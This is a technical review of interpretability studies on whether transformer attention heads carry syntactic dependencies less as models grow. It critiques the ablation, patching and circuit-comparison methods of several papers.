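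Redundancy changes the shares again. Suppose two heads replace the one, each copying the signal and adding 0.5 to the gap, and the block adds 3 as long as at least one copy arrives. The gap is still 4, and removing both heads still reduces it to zero. But removing either head alone reduces it by only 0.5, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time and adds up the reductions gives attention 25% instead of 57%. The same calculation with probabilities gives attention only 8%. If larger models have more redundant heads, attention's share measured this way will fall with size even when attention still carries all the information.

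The choice of examples also affects how important attention appears. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses activation patching between pairs of words to study how a model assembles a word from two tokens. When the two words had the same first token, patching the first layer's attention output at the second token closed 1% of the gap between successful and failed words, while patching the MLP output closed 53%. Patching attention had little effect because attention brought nearly the same information from the first token in both words. Patching between two sentences that differ only in the last word would make attention look unimportant for the same reason.

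### MLP units and agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of grammatical phenomena, covering all 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Its units are entries of the vector that a layer outputs, whereas the MLP neurons in the agreement circuit of Pythia 1B are entries of the longer vector inside an MLP block.

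For each set, they recorded every unit's activity at the last token of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They used a t-test to select the 1% of units with the clearest difference in the size of their activity, which is 870 of 87,040 units in Gemma 3 4B. The units selected from two separate halves of a set overlapped by 63% to 95%. The overlap was about 1% in a control that randomly labeled acceptable sentences "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

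To test whether the units matter, the researchers selected them on half of the pairs, set them to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for the same number of random units. The gap narrowed when the setup changed. With 5% of units instead of 1%, the losses were 15.17 and 12.72 points. With an average value in place of zero, they were 7.88 and 5.82. That average was a single number for all the units in a model, so this was not a mean ablation in the usual sense. The number was nearly zero in five of the models but often not in GPT-2 XL.

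The paper's main finding is that different kinds of agreement share units. On average, two sets that test determiner-noun agreement ("that chair") share 69% of their units, and two that test subject-verb agreement share 40%. Outside agreement, no category averages more than 14%.

The seven models cannot show a trend with size because they come from seven developers and differ in depth, width and training data, including the number of training languages (from one to more than 140). DeepSeek's model, with 6.9 billion parameters, lost 0.76 points when the researchers zeroed its selected units, while Mistral's, with 7.2 billion, lost 12.72. Gemma, with 4.3 billion, lost the most, at 20.91 points. Differences this large between models of nearly the same size would hide any moderate effect of scale.

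In a second search, Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked at the outputs of attention and MLP blocks separately. Both outputs have the same number of entries, so selecting units at random would take about half from each. The search selected mainly MLP units for agreement, and attention units for filler-gap relations, binding and negative polarity items. The paper suggests that MLP blocks tend to be involved in local dependencies and attention in long-distance ones.

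The ranking of the 67 sets fits this suggestion only roughly. All eight sets on determiner-noun agreement, which is a very local link, are among the twelve with the highest MLP shares. But a set on questions with an object gap has a higher MLP share than the corresponding set with a subject gap, although a subject gap is usually closer to its filler. A set on polarity items has the highest MLP share.

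### Responding is not replacing

The MLP units' responses to agreement still depend on attention, so MLP blocks have not taken over the task. The researchers recorded the units at the last token of each sentence. BLiMP's sentences end with a punctuation mark, so this token is a full stop in both "Rachelle had bought that chair." and "Rachelle had bought that chairs." An MLP unit can respond to the difference there only if attention has brought information from the earlier words.

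The polarity set at the top of the ranking may be an exception that supports this explanation. It contrasts a question with a statement, which normally end in different punctuation marks. If they do here, MLP units at the last token can distinguish them without attention.

Units at the end of the sentence also respond too late to choose the verb, which the model had to predict several words earlier. Some of them may be responding to something odd in the sentence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested a related possibility by replacing nouns and verbs in acceptable sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The agreement units overlapped by 13% with the units that responded to these substitutions, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement.

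The ablation result also doesn't separate the contributions of attention and MLP blocks, because the 7.61-point loss came from zeroing units in the residual stream, which sums the outputs of both. The researchers did not ablate the attention and MLP units they found in the second search.

Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of how much each kind of unit contributes. In Pythia 1B, a single head accounts for most of the agreement circuit's effect, and the filler-gap heads that Kumon and Yanaka found in that model also help with agreement across a distracting noun.

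*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that attention heads can carry out the computation of an MLP layer, although the construction needs several orders of magnitude more heads. MLP blocks can't replace attention because they can't move information between words.

Some search models represent a whole document by the vector at its last token. According to *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), these models can no longer tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones when researchers drop attention layers, but largely keep this ability with fewer MLP layers. Models that average the vectors at all positions are less affected by dropping attention layers, because averaging also combines information from the whole document.

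### The 65% figure

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) attribute 65% of the causal contribution in syntactic transformations to MLP blocks and 35% to attention. They studied Llama 3 8B after training it further on ten types of sentence transformation. These included turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher", forming questions, and changing "It seems that John is happy" into "John seems to be happy".

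The researchers set the output of one attention head or one MLP block to zero at a time. For each component $c$, they measured how far the probability of the correct token $t^*$ fell after the text $s$:

$$\Delta p^{(c)} = p(t^*\mid s) - p_{c\leftarrow 0}(t^*\mid s)$$

They then added up the losses over all layers to get the two shares. This method gave attention 66% in the toy model with one head and 8% with two redundant heads. The paper also reports that several heads contribute to each transformation and that none is a bottleneck. Ablating one component at a time can underestimate attention most severely under these conditions.

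An MLP block is also much larger than an attention head. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads but only 32 MLP blocks, so zeroing one block removes far more of the model than zeroing one head. Zeroing a block can also leave later layers with inputs unlike any they received in training, so some of the loss may reflect general damage rather than the block's part in the transformation.

The task also limits how to interpret the 35%. To write "The exams were graded", the model has to copy "exams" from the original sentence, which is impossible without attention, so it could not do 65% of the task with MLP blocks alone. In this experiment, Chen and colleagues tested only English and only single transformations, and they warn that the results may not hold for larger models. They report shares for whole rewriting operations, not separately for subjects, objects or other dependency relations.

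### Constant attention patterns

Ablation can also target one property of attention while leaving the rest in place. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether models need attention weights that depend on the sentence. For each head $h$, they averaged its matrix of attention weights over a collection of texts $D$ and used the average for every input:

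$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A^h_i$$

An attention head with a constant pattern might always give 0.6 of its weight to the previous word and 0.1 to the one before that. It still carries information between words, but it can't shift its weight to the subject when the subject's position varies.

The six models were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all bidirectional. Hassid and colleagues froze the models' weights and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Performance fell by an average of 8% when every head used constant patterns. When only half of the heads did, it hardly changed in most cases and sometimes improved.

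The average hides large differences between tasks. Some of the paper's detailed figures for RoBERTa are below. CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is acceptable, and it is scored with a correlation, so guessing scores about zero. MNLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. The last two tasks are finding names and identifying parts of speech.

| Task | Model | Original | Constant patterns | Heads removed |
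|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | base | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| CoLA | large | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| MNLI | base | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| MNLI | large | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Names | base | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Names | large | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | base | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Parts of speech | large | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The score on CoLA, the task closest to syntax, falls by 34% in the base model and 36% in the large one. The paper's statement that no drop exceeds 20% can therefore be true of CoLA only if drops are measured in points rather than as a percentage of the original score. Removing the heads altogether lowers the CoLA score far more than fixing their patterns does.

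Performance drops by more than the 8% average suggests when the models predict hidden words, the task most of them were trained on. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by 1 to 1.5 from around 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialised for that task, because the increase was only 0.44 in ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task.

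They also found that, across the six models, those with higher average scores had larger relative drops. Averaged over all six tasks, the drop is about 9% for RoBERTa-base and 12% for RoBERTa-large. This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models relied less on input-dependent attention.

But a better model also has more performance to lose, so a fairer measure is the share of the heads' total contribution that disappears when their attention patterns become constant. On CoLA, this share is $(0.47-0.31)/(0.47-0.09) = 42\%$ for the base model and 43% for the large one, which is almost no difference. On MNLI, the large model still loses more, at 87% compared with 75%. The RoBERTa results are therefore mixed evidence that the larger model depends more on attention patterns that vary with the input, and no evidence that it depends less on them.

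### Constant patterns in decoders

No study seems to have repeated this experiment on the usual decoder models with a test for each grammatical relation. The closest work trains new models with restricted attention, so the other components can compensate during training.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained decoders whose attention patterns were the same for every input. They also trained a decoder with an additional MLP in place of attention in every layer, so that no information could move between tokens. All versions of a given size had the same number of parameters. The table shows their perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

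| Attention | 500 million parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| Constant in every second layer | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Constant in every layer | 84.8 | 54.9 |
| None | 993.5 | – |

The model without attention had a perplexity of 993.5 whether it received 128 tokens of context or 2,048. All the models that could move information between tokens improved with longer contexts.

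Constant attention patterns in every layer roughly double perplexity at both model sizes, while constant patterns in half of the layers raise it very little. A decoder evidently needs some input-dependent attention, but much less than the standard design provides. The increase is slightly smaller in the larger model (2.0 times the standard perplexity, against 2.2), but that model also had three times as much training data and normalised its queries and keys.

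Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, show more clearly what constant attention patterns cannot do. In one task, the model receives a list of paired symbols and must give the partner of one of them. A standard decoder was right 100% of the time, as was one whose MLP blocks kept their random starting weights. Accuracy was 97% with random query and key matrices, which still let attention vary with the input, but only 11% with constant random attention. Finding a verb's subject is a similar problem, since the right word can be at different distances and the model has to identify it by its content.

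In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) selected the 25% of heads whose patterns varied least, fixed those patterns halfway through training and continued training the rest of the model. Perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention in a 124-million-parameter model and 0.51% higher in a billion-parameter model. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model, so some heads depend on their input much less than others.

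The slightly lower penalty at a billion parameters may be due to longer contexts rather than model size. The larger model worked with contexts of about 8,000 tokens and the smaller one with about 4,000, and Li and colleagues found that longer contexts alone reduced the penalty in the 124-million-parameter model.

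## Comparing the mechanism across model sizes

No published study seems to have directly tested whether attention matters less in larger models for specific grammatical relations, such as subject, object and oblique. Such a test would intervene on attention in models of several sizes, one relation at a time. The size comparisons for filler-gap relations and verb agreement cover one phenomenon each, and they don't measure how much of the effect depends on the leading attention heads at each size. A few other studies compare models of different sizes, but their tasks are only partly grammatical.

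### What a direct test would need

Switching off all attention would be uninformative, because it would cut the verb off from a distant subject in a standard Transformer of any size. A more useful quantity is the share of the effect that travels directly from one word to the other. For relation $r$, let $G_r$ be the log ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong next word. Researchers would then take everything that the heads copy directly from the partner word to the position of the prediction, replace it with its average over many sentences, and measure the ratio again:

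$$D_r = \frac{G_r - G_r^{\text{cut}}}{G_r}$$

After "The key to the cabinets", this intervention cuts the direct link from "cabinets" to "key" in every head, but information can still pass through "to". If $D_r$ falls as models grow, more of the information is taking indirect routes. Yao and colleagues have already measured the direct link for one head in Pythia 1B by exchanging the information that head takes from the subject. Researchers could test whether the computation also spreads over more heads by counting how many they must remove together to halve $G_r$.

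Each relation also needs sentence pairs in which the earlier word determines the later one. For subjects and determiners, these pairs can rely on agreement. For prepositions, *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) uses pairs such as "The courier delivered the package to the", where the model should predict "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", where it should predict "truck".

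The models being compared should come from one family, with several training runs of each size, and should handle the test sentences about equally well. Few existing comparisons meet even two of these conditions.

### What changes along with size

The number of parameters combines depth, width and the number of heads, which do not always grow together. Pythia shows this clearly:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Stream width | Width per head |
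|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 64 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 64 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 256 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 128 |

If one head dominates agreement more strongly in Pythia 1B than in Pythia 410M, this could be because the 1B model has fewer, wider heads. Comparing the 410M and 1.4B models would be cleaner, since they have the same number of layers and heads.

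Whether a head appears to move as models grow also depends on whether its position is given as a layer number or as a fraction of the model's depth. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the most important head for one task moves "progressively deeper" in larger Pythia models, from layer 8 to layer 12 to layer 16. These models have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so relative to depth the head moves earlier, from about two thirds of the way up in the smallest model to halfway up in the other two. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which examines how nine Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, reports depth as a fraction for this reason. Fractions can also mislead if a computation needs a fixed number of layers.

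Removing a head can damage a model without lowering its accuracy. Suppose a small model has an agreement gap of 2 and a large one a gap of 6, and removing a head lowers both by 3. The small model now prefers the wrong verb and the large one still prefers the right verb, so judged by accuracy, only the small model needed the head. The absolute loss is the same in both models, but it is 150% of the small model's original gap and 50% of the large one's. A comparison therefore has to report the gap before and after removal, and preferably use models that start with similar gaps.

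Choosing sentences that each model gets right does not solve this problem, because the larger model's set then includes harder sentences. Venkatesh tested factual recall once on all the facts a model recalled correctly and once on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models recalled correctly. Reducing Pythia 6.9B's accuracy by 80% required removing 4 heads with the first set of facts and 93 with the second.

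Tokenisation can change the task between model families. If one model treats "cabinets" as a single token and another splits it into "cabinet" and "s", the plural marker is in a different place and the distance to the verb changes. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using only nouns and verbs that are single tokens. Models in the same family usually share a tokeniser, which is another reason to compare sizes within one family.

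Comparing models within one family does not fully control for training data. All the main Pythia models train for 143,000 steps on the same text, so the 160M model receives about 43 times as much text per parameter as the 6.9B model and may be closer to the best performance it can reach. Matching models by accuracy instead of training step would not fix this, because the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B kept changing long after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

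Finally, models of the same size differ because they start from different random weights. Across the ten runs of Pythia 410M, accuracy on agreement at step 2,000 ranged from 88.5% to 100%, and at the end of training the runs relied on their leading heads to different degrees. If the leading head's share of the effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then with ten runs at each of two sizes, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of $15\sqrt{2/10} \approx 6.7$ points. A real difference of less than about 13 points would be easy to miss, and with one run per size, that figure would rise to about 42 points.

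### The best of many heads

A comparison of the best heads favours the model with more of them. Suppose the alignment scores of a model's heads follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best of $n$ heads is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] \approx \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-0.375}{n+0.25}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the distribution into a number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the best of 144 heads should score about 0.43:

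$$0.30 + 0.05 \times 2.63 \approx 0.43$$

For 1,200 heads, the multiplier is 3.28 and the expected best score is 0.46. The larger model appears to have a better syntactic head, although its heads are no better on average.

This bias is too small to explain most of the differences between the decoders that Sashida and colleagues compared. GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B have between 1,024 and 1,200 heads, so if their head scores had the same mean and spread, their expected best scores would differ by only about 0.002. The bias also can't explain the increase in the best subject score from 0.590 in BERT-base to 0.671 in BERT-large. Going from 144 to 384 heads raises the multiplier by about 0.32, so the standard deviation would have to be about 0.26 to produce this increase. The average head in BERT-base would then need a negative score, which is impossible.

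A few attention heads specialise, so attention isn't normally distributed across heads. In Pythia 14M, *Start Making Sense(s)* found a head whose attention to the word that resolves an ambiguity was 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If attention were normally distributed across the model's 24 heads, the highest value should be only about 2 standard deviations above the average. Pythia 410M had more heads with unusually high attention to that word, which the paper calls unsurprising, since the larger model has 16 times as many heads.

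Measurement error adds to the bias. A head that truly matches 30% of subjects will score between about 24% and 36% on most samples of 200 sentences, and the highest-scoring head is likely to have scored above its true rate. Choosing the head on one half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half removes this part of the bias. The larger model would still have the advantage of more heads, which researchers could remove by repeatedly drawing 144 of its heads at random and averaging the best score over the draws.

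### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can understate a head's importance because later components may partly compensate for its loss. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must add "Mary" to a sentence about John and Mary that breaks off after "John gave a drink to". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that removing the heads that copy "Mary" activated a backup head and weakened other heads that had been suppressing the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that whole attention layers can compensate for each other in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training and had been suggested as a cause of this compensation.

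Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. Here a head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word, the score from which the model computes the word's probability. If no later component reacted to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect did. They define the difference as self-repair:

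$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output in Pythia 1B with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and replacing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

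Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so rescaling offsets almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling should matter less for agreement, where researchers measure the difference between two verbs' logits. The same 2% rescaling would add only 0.07 to Pythia 1B's agreement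 gap of 3.48.

Other repair comes from neurons that oppose the head in the intact model. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's function. In Llama 7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such opposition is a permanent feature of the intact model, and cites a study of 18 models by Oskin in which the total effect of the components opposing the predicted word was a median of seven times that of the components supporting it.

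This may explain part of the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B, where five neurons weaken the preference for the right verb. If these neurons respond to the number signal from head L13 H7, the head's 67% necessity is its support for the right verb minus the opposing effect it has through them. Backup heads are probably not a large factor, because a head that takes over only when the number signal is missing should lower the necessity of L13 H7 but not its sufficiency, and the two are almost equal.

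It is unclear whether self-repair grows with model size. Rushing and Nanda found it in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B, but they do not report a trend. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies it in retrieval heads, which find a needed item earlier in the text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more and 0.32 from weaker opposition, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. The paper argues that compression does more harm in larger models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models simply repair damage better, but the initial damage could also be greater in larger models. Retrieval heads may also behave differently from heads that handle grammar.

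If self-repair increases with size, removing one head at a time would make larger models seem less dependent on attention even if every head did the same work as in smaller models. Removing the main heads together with their backups would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because normalisation and opposing neurons would still compensate for the loss.

### Grouped-query attention

Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. With $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, query head $i$ computes

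$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

Qwen2.5 7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so each group of seven query heads shares the same keys and values.

Venkatesh argues that this design matters more than size for how concentrated a circuit is. He compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. They performed three tasks: the task with John and Mary, continuing a random sequence of tokens that had occurred earlier, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. He then removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took:

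| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts each model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia 160M could not continue the repeated sequences at all, so its figure for that task is not meaningful. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals for factual recall, which contradicts its table.

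The contrast between the families is much weaker than it looks. Removing a key-value head in Qwen disables the six or seven query heads that share it. On the task with names, Pythia needed only two to five removals of single heads, so its circuits are at least as concentrated as Qwen's when measured in query heads. On repeated sequences, the six removals in Qwen2.5 7B could have disabled up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Only factual recall clearly supports the claim, and even there Pythia 6.9B needed just four removals on the facts it knew. A fairer test would remove heads from Pythia in groups of six or seven.

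The most important heads also differ in position. For the task with names, Venkatesh reports the following:

| Model | Preference for the right name (logits) | Loss from removing the top head | Layer of the top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 8 of 12 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 12 of 24 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 16 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 23 of 24 |
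| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 0 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0 of 28 |

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads are in layer 0, the first layer, so they cannot be the whole circuit. Heads in this layer receive only the words and their positions. At "to", they cannot yet identify "Mary" as the right answer, because that requires the information that "John" has occurred twice. They can help by marking the second "John" as a repetition, but a later head must move "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

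Removing these first-layer heads may also damage the model in general, since every later layer depends on the first layer's output. Removing all the heads in this layer also reduced accuracy on factual recall by 97.2% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model. Venkatesh checked for general damage by removing a random head from the middle of the model, which did no harm, but this is a weak control for heads in the first layer. Removing a different key-value head from layer 0, or measuring how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text, would be more informative.

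After the removal, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave "John" a logit about one higher than "Mary". This could mean that the heads had a specific role in suppressing the repeated name, or that a damaged model defaults to the name that occurs more often.

The models' preferences are weak to begin with. A difference of 0.29 logits makes the right name only about 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one, so a small disturbance can count as 80% damage. The estimate of each head's importance also uses only 20 sentences, so in a model with 1,024 heads, some of the top-ranked ones are probably there by luck.

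Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokeniser and training method as well as in their attention. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

Comparisons within Pythia are more relevant to the effect of size, but their results are inconsistent. From the 1.4B to the 6.9B model, the number of heads that must be removed rises from 22 to 28 for repeated sequences. For facts, it rises from 50 to 93 when both models are tested on the same facts, but falls from 36 to 4 when they are not. As a share of all heads, the number falls in every case, including from 5.7% to 2.7% for repeated sequences and from 13% to 9% for shared facts. In those two cases, whether the larger model distributes the computation more widely depends on whether researchers use the number of heads or the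 percentage.

None of these tasks tests a labelled dependency relation. In the task with names, a model can answer by choosing the name that appears only once, without working out who gave what to whom.

### Semantic roles in Pythia and Llama

The pairs with "office" and "truck" are closer to grammar because in both sentences a preposition determines the role of the noun that follows, and that noun usually has an oblique relation to the verb. Aljaafari and colleagues used such pairs to find circuits for four roles (beneficiary, instrument, location and time) in Pythia 14M, 410M and 1B and in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They scored the connections between components with a gradient-based method and kept the 200 strongest.

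To compare two models, they took the 30 most important components in each and divided the number the models shared by the number that appeared in either list. They did the same for connections:

| Models compared | Shared components | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M and 410M | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Pythia 14M and 1B | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 1B and Llama 1B | 0.59 | 0.17 |

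They conclude that models of different sizes reuse similar components but connect them differently. However, the comparison appears to match components by layer and number, treating head 2 of layer 12 in one model as the same component as head 2 of layer 12 in another. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so sharing a number doesn't make two heads in separately trained models equivalent.

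MLP blocks alone could produce most of the overlap. Each layer has only one, and the circuits in Pythia 1B consist mainly of MLP blocks, with two to seven attention heads among 18 to 22 components. The lists can also include the model's input and output. If the 30-component lists for Pythia 410M and 1B shared only the first 16 MLP blocks, the input and the output, their overlap would be $18/(60-18) \approx 0.43$, almost exactly the reported figure. The results for Pythia 14M are even less informative, because that model has only 24 heads and 6 MLP blocks, so a list of its 30 most important components includes nearly every component.

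The circuits are compact at every size. Depending on the role, 15 to 18 components account for 95% of the scores in Pythia 14M, 23 to 28 in Pythia 410M and 22 to 25 in Pythia 1B. But the 95% covers only connections that the researchers had already selected, so some concentration is inevitable. Some of the supporting data is also unreliable. For two roles, the concentration figures for Pythia 14M and 410M are identical to three decimal places, and the 14M figures are incompatible with the component counts.

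The 2025 version of the paper says in its abstract that larger models sometimes bypass localised circuits. The evidence for this seems to be the beneficiary role. In Pythia 14M, the circuits for all roles eventually met the researchers' criterion for necessity, but in Pythia 1B, removing the beneficiary circuit never did enough consistent harm to meet it. The larger model may have a second route, or the method may have missed important parts of the circuit. The criterion also looks doubtful, because it classes the time circuit in Pythia 1B as necessary at step 0, before any training. The version published the following year (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) no longer mentions a bypass in its abstract and gives the range of overlap as 24% to 51% instead of 24% to 59%.

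Even if the bypass were real, the model would still need attention. In these sentences it makes its prediction at "the", one word after the preposition, so a head has to carry information from the preposition to "the". The circuit for time in Pythia 1B contains no attention heads at step 71,000, so the necessary head must have fallen below the threshold for inclusion. A circuit diagram can therefore easily understate the role of attention.

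### Garden-path sentences

In a study on the Zenodo research repository, Ichikawa concludes that small models process syntax in their early layers, while larger models spread this processing across more layers. The evidence comes from garden-path sentences, whose beginnings invite a wrong analysis. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers usually take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". Language models similarly give an unusually low probability to the word that reveals the correct structure.

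Ichikawa found this effect in all five models tested, from the GPT-2, Llama and OPT families. Ablating layer 0 in the smaller models reduced it by 83%. As in Qwen, this is weak evidence that layer 0 handles syntax, because a model without a working first layer may predict every word badly. That would shrink the difference between a surprising word and an ordinary one. To rule this out, a study would have to show that the same ablation leaves other kinds of surprise intact, such as the response to an implausible noun. Removing one layer should also do less harm to a deeper model, because it is a smaller part of the whole, even if deeper and shallower models organise syntax in the same way.

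The study also introduces a redundancy score that measures how much the heads in a layer work together. For inputs shorter than about four tokens, the score is between 1 and 2, which Ichikawa interprets as heads working independently. For longer inputs, it is above 36 and reaches 356. This comparison is between input lengths, not model sizes. The five models come from three families, so differences in size are also hard to separate from differences in training and design. A garden-path effect involves abandoning one analysis of a sentence for another, which affects several dependency relations at once.

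### From billions to a trillion parameters

The largest models with openly available weights now have about a trillion parameters. Pythia 6.9B, the largest ordinary-attention model in Venkatesh's comparison, is about 145 times smaller. Aljaafari and colleagues studied models with up to about a billion parameters. Kumon and Yanaka studied filler-gap relations in models up to Gemma 3 12B. The work on grammatical number as a single axis included models up to Qwen2.5 32B, but did not examine how attention moves the number information. Any claim about how today's largest models link words is therefore an extrapolation from models at least ten times smaller.

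Compression studies do cover larger models. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* found that removing many attention layers causes little loss in performance. Pruning made Llama 3 70B 43.4% faster with only a 1.8% drop in performance. This suggests that large models have more attention layers than they need for many tasks. It does not show which syntactic dependencies relied on the removed layers, or whether the remaining layers compute them instead. General benchmarks are also a poor test of grammar, since a model can often answer a question correctly after misreading one of its dependencies.

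Parameter count also means something different for the largest models. Most trillion-parameter models are mixtures of experts, which replace the MLP block in most layers with many alternative blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Adding experts multiplies the MLP parameters but leaves the number of attention heads unchanged. A trend measured from Pythia 160M to Pythia 6.9B, where attention and MLP parameters grow together, would not predict the effect of adding experts.

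## Training models with more or less syntactic attention

Ablation measures what a trained model loses when a head is removed. It cannot show whether the model could have learned the same grammar without such heads, because the rest of the network developed alongside them. To find out, researchers discourage syntactic heads from the start of training, or supply syntactic information from outside, and then test what the model learns.

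### When syntactic heads appear

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* tracked the overall alignment score across three training runs of BERT-base. This score measures how often the best attention head for each relation picks out the correct partner word. It stayed low at first, then rose abruptly, while the model's prediction error fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply slightly later, once the alignment score had levelled off.

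To date each rise, the paper looks for the sharpest upward bend in the curve. If $f(t)$ is a score at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps, the bend is at

$$\arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

A score that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 to 0.40 rises by 0.02 and then by 0.28, so its bend at the middle point is $0.28 - 0.02 = 0.26$. The jump remained when the researchers measured the attention weight itself instead of counting hits. Counting hits could create a false jump, because a head's attention to the right word might grow slowly but count only once that word ranks first.

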